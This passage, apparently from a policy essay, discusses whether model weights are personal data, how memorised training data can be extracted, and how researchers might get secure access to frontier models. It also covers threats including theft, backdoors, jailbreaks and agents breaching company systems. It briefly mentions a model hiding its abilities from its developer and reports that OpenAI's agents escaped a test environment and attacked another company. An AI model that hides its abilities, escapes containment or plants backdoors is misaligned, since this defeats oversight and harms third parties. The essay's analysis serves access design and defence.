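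Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) came to a different conclusion. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's authority had requested, the board accepts that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. Personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Some models clearly contain personal data, such as one that a company has fine-tuned on recordings of somebody's voice to imitate them.

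For other models trained on personal data, the board wants national authorities to decide case by case whether the model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and very unlikely that a user could obtain such data by asking it questions, deliberately or by accident. The company has to supply evidence that the model meets both conditions.

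Hamburg's argument about fragments seems weak. A compressed file can hold a letter without containing a single readable word of it. The test should be whether someone can recover a fact about Mia Müller from the weights as a whole, and the answer depends on the model.

### What models memorise

Carlini and colleagues, whose 2020 experiment the EDPB cites, got OpenAI's GPT-2 to produce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data, including some that had appeared in only one document. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave much larger models the start of a passage and calculated the probability that each model would continue it word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, though the models had not memorised most of the books tested.

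The experiment shows that weights can hold long texts almost exactly, though the text was a bestseller, which isn't personal data and appears online far more often than most people's phone numbers. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that weights hold only patterns of language. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), also takes the view that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

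Because the legal test is about likelihood, it matters how often someone can try. If a model produces a certain phone number with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the number takes four tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.2. Then p = 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so a single attempt would almost certainly fail. With 1,000 attempts, the probability P of getting the number at least once is about 0.80, and asking 1,000 short questions costs very little.

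A stranger would find it hard to use the result, because the correct number would come up only once or twice among a thousand answers. Someone with the training data, such as the company that built the model, could pick it out immediately, so Hamburg's point about checking holds only for attackers without that data. An authority with access to the logits wouldn't need to ask the thousand questions, since it could calculate p by multiplying four probabilities.

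### The view from each holder

The same weights might therefore be personal data for one holder and not for another. The Swiss law firm VISCHER had suggested something similar in *Language models with and without personal data* (July 2024), according to which the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the outputs.

The Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a related question in *EDPS v SRB*, a dispute about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte could not tell from the comments alone who had written them. Some of the writers complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

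The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) settled three points. An opinion relates to the person who holds it, and no further analysis is needed to establish that. Pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient, who may have no realistic way of identifying anybody. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte could later. The court decided the case under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the GDPR defines personal data identically.

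The case wasn't about AI and doesn't resolve the dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB, but it makes it more plausible that the answer depends on who has access. A company with the training data could hold personal data in its weights, while a researcher who sees a few layers of activations in a secure environment might have no means of identifying anyone.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data that could identify somebody would not necessarily have counted as personal data. The EDPB, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the member states objected. The Council of the EU announced the governments' common position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating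 stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

The governments would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that companies could rely on their "legitimate interest", while people would keep a right to object. But the campaign group noyb, chaired by Max Schrems, warns in *AI* (2026) that almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful. None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to agree its own position in February, and only then can it negotiate with the governments.

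| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does the GDPR cover training on personal data? | Yes, as both Hamburg and the EDPB accept |
| Does it cover what a chatbot writes about a real person? | Yes, as both accept |
| Are the weights of a model built to imitate a person's voice personal data? | Yes, according to the EDPB |
| Are the weights of a general language model personal data? | Open: no according to Hamburg, case by case according to the EDPB |

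A frontier developer would probably struggle to show that its model is anonymous. These models learn from enormous amounts of text about real people, and users expect them to answer questions about public figures. But each authority would have to find that a particular model is not anonymous, and the developer could challenge that finding in court.

### Why a yes would help little

If a court ruled that the weights of every frontier model are personal data, people whose details were in the training data could ask the company what it holds about them and demand corrections or deletion. It isn't clear, though, how a company would delete one person from a trillion weights without retraining the model. The data protection authority could also insist on seeing the weights. These rights and powers would protect people from the misuse of information about them.

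Data protection law would do very little to protect the public from a dangerous model. A model that helps someone make a weapon, or hides its abilities from its developer, may reveal no personal information. If the company could remove every personal detail from the weights, it would satisfy data protection law, but the model would be just as dangerous.

Researchers wouldn't gain a right of access either. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data about themselves. Its research provisions make it easier for holders to use or share data for science, but don't require them to give researchers access. In some areas researchers have something close to a right of access, but it comes from separate laws such as the European Health Data Space Regulation and Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

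Classifying model weights as personal data could even make it harder for researchers to get access. A company would need a legal basis for showing the weights to outsiders, and it might have to tell people in the training data who the recipients were, which was the duty at issue in the SRB case. The GDPR makes exceptions when informing people would take disproportionate effort, but a company that wanted to turn researchers away could still say that it was protecting privacy.

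The main benefit of classifying model weights as personal data would be the authority's power of inspection, but it may have that power even if they are not. Under the EDPB's test, an authority has to examine a company's evidence before it can accept that a model is anonymous, so it can start investigating while the question is still open. But it would be looking for personal data such as phone numbers and medical histories, and it would mostly review the company's own documents. If the governments' version of the Digital Omnibus passes, even the rights of people whose data was used in training will be weaker.

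### Confidential records about companies

Secure research environments protect businesses as well as people, so the objection also rests on a false assumption. Statistics offices hold detailed returns from businesses on their sales, costs and investment, and they give researchers access to these under much the same rules as census records.

Under British law, information about a company can count as "personal information". Section 39 of the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 makes it a crime to unlawfully disclose personal information from the official statistics system, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The section defines the term as information that relates to and identifies a particular person, "including a body corporate". The GDPR, by contrast, doesn't protect companies.

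US laws on official statistics protect data about firms as well as people. Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census, forbids any publication that would identify "any particular establishment or individual". CIPSEA, the general statute on confidential statistics, also protects both people and organisations that supply data. The EU's 2009 regulation on European statistics likewise requires businesses' data to stay confidential, but allows access to it for scientific purposes.

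Business records are often held in the same places as personal ones. The ONS Secure Research Service holds business surveys alongside data on individuals, and economists study the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database in the same American data centres as the census records. The dominance rules that output checkers apply exist largely to protect big firms. So accreditation, locked rooms, output checks and criminal penalties already protect commercial secrets, and they could protect a model without anyone having to decide whether its weights are personal data.

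Firms are mostly required to provide these records. Under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, the British government can require businesses to answer its surveys, and the American economic census is compulsory too. A firm can't choose which economists will later study its return. Researchers would need something close to this for AI companies, whose permission they currently have to ask for. Trade secret law needn't prevent it, because the EU's 2016 directive leaves in place rules that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest.

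The comparison has two limits. First, statistical law protects a firm partly by hiding it among others in the published results, and a paper on whether GPT-6 lies can't hide which company it concerns. Second, American law even makes a firm's own copies of its census returns immune from legal process, so nobody can use them in court against the firm without its consent. An AI company might reasonably ask for similar protection for the raw prompts and activations that researchers see. The protection shouldn't extend to the findings, because the public would then pay for research that no regulator could act on.

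The other limit is that a thief could do more with stolen weights than with a company's cost figures. A competitor might pay something for the figures, but it would still have to build its own factory, whereas the weights are the product itself.

### Seven threats

The RUSI study of secure access is the most detailed attempt so far to work out what could go wrong. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, sorted the threats into seven categories, and rated how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. The table shows their ratings for three kinds of access, with a dash where they gave no rating.

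| Threat | What happens | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or training an imitation on the answers | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the company's methods to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by adding a backdoor | – | – | High |
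| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the model's safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals a researcher's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | An account still works after the project ends, and someone exploits it | Medium | – | High |

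Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of the model to cause real harm, as a consequence of the other threats. They rate the risk as medium for access that allows asking the model questions or reading its internals, and high for access that allows changing those internals.

A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely or that the damage would be great. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Asking questions is rated high for jailbreaks, but every paying customer can ask a released model questions, so a few more researchers add almost nothing to that risk. The study's example of theft through questions is also commercial, namely OpenAI's 2025 allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on answers it had collected from OpenAI's models.

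The matrix's column for reading internals covers too many kinds of access for a single rating. The high rating for theft makes sense for someone who can read all the weights. But the same column includes a team that reads activations from five layers on the company's own machines and has no weights to steal. Anyone using the matrix to decide on a permit would have to split that column first.

Most of these threats are familiar to people who run data services. UK Biobank had trouble with borrowed logins, and former employees in Ontario could still open confidential databases. Differencing resembles capability reconstruction because in both, someone assembles a secret from harmless-looking pieces. Manipulation and jailbreaks have no real counterpart in data services. A researcher who corrupts a working copy of a health dataset spoils one analysis, but one who plants a backdoor in a model could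 affect everyone who uses it later, if the company deployed that copy.

The controls are familiar too. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys, environments that block exports, reviews of what researchers did in each session, and checklists for ending access. They assign every technical control to the developer and nearly all the others to the developer and evaluator jointly. Their study deliberately leaves out access by regulators, so nobody in the scheme checks whether the developer did its share, a role a public supervisor could fill.

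### Two incidents in October 2026

Two security incidents at AI companies in October 2026 show that outside researchers are not the only security risk to consider. In one, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, whom they accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

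In the other incident, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

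Nobody reported stolen weights in either case, though both assurances came from the companies. In RUSI's terms, a recording of executives or internal messages would be more useful for capability reconstruction than for theft of the model. The engineer was an employee and Cathedral's agents got in through a supplier's software, so neither incident involved an outside team with a research permit.

A company could draw the opposite lesson, that it already has enough weak points and shouldn't add another. That is a good argument against giving researchers accounts on the company's general systems, but a much weaker one against giving them a separate environment that connects only to one checkpoint. A researcher in that environment would have no route to the salary records, and neither would someone who stole the researcher's login.

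### The differences that remain

Even with the objection about personal data resolved, a model differs from a health database in several ways that affect how access should be designed.

When a hospital mishandles medical records, the patients can complain to the data protection authority. A dangerous model may harm anyone or no one, so no particular person has a similar right to ask why a company turned researchers away. The law could create such a right, most obviously for researchers whose applications were rejected, followed by the company's employees and registered public-interest groups. The GDPR already lets people authorise non-profit groups to complain for them, and member states can allow such groups to act on their own initiative. Schrems's case against Facebook showed that one determined complainant can achieve a lot, though it took nearly ten years.

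A theft of model weights can't be undone, and a single theft can take the whole model. This is partly true of health data, since nobody can recall the copies of UK Biobank's records that researchers have already downloaded. But stolen health data has to reach someone who can exploit it before it does harm, while anyone with enough computers can run stolen weights and train the safeguards out of them. Fines and prison sentences may deter theft but can't reverse it, so the weights should stay on machines that researchers can't copy from, with limits on how much data can leave. For the rare project that needs the weights themselves, the supervisor could require an older model, because models lose much of their commercial value once better ones appear, whereas a diagnosis can embarrass someone for life. An old model with dangerous abilities would still be dangerous, so age shouldn't be the only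 criterion.

Nobody can anonymise a model. Researchers can do some of their work on open models, but those may lack the behaviour they want to study. A company could provide a closer substitute by training a small model with the same methods as its large one and opening it to any accredited researcher. It could also make a research version whose training data leaves out material on weapons. Both would cost the company money, and results might not carry over to the original model. A probe that detects lies in the small model could still miss them in the large one, but the team would at least have good evidence to support an application for a permit to study the large model.

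Some research changes the model. Epidemiologists never need to alter a patient's diagnosis, but safety researchers may want to fine-tune a model to find out what it can do without its safeguards. They should work on a copy, record its fingerprint before and after, and delete it when the project ends. Customers would never use that copy, but while it exists it may be the most dangerous version of the model. Unlike health records, it may also act on its own. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and attacked another company. A copy without safeguards should therefore have no internet connection and only the tools the experiment requires, and the permit should treat network connections and tools as part of the access.

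Finally, a few rival companies hold all the frontier models. The data behind official statistics come from thousands of firms, but a public office collects them and can let a researcher compare one firm with another. A researcher who wants to test whether lie detectors work equally well on Claude, GPT and Gemini has to persuade three competitors. Each may worry about coming last, and the comparison fails if any of them refuses. A supervisor could approve the project once for all three and require each company to offer the same interface and measurements. Each company would see only its own results before publication.

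The small number of holders also makes the supervisor's job easier. A European health data access body has to deal with every hospital, insurer and registry in its country, many of which have old computers and no spare staff. A supervisor of frontier models would deal with perhaps half a dozen companies, all of which have excellent engineers and already run secure systems for their own researchers. But each company could afford to fight the supervisor in court for years, and any of them could stop offering its models in a country whose rules it disliked.
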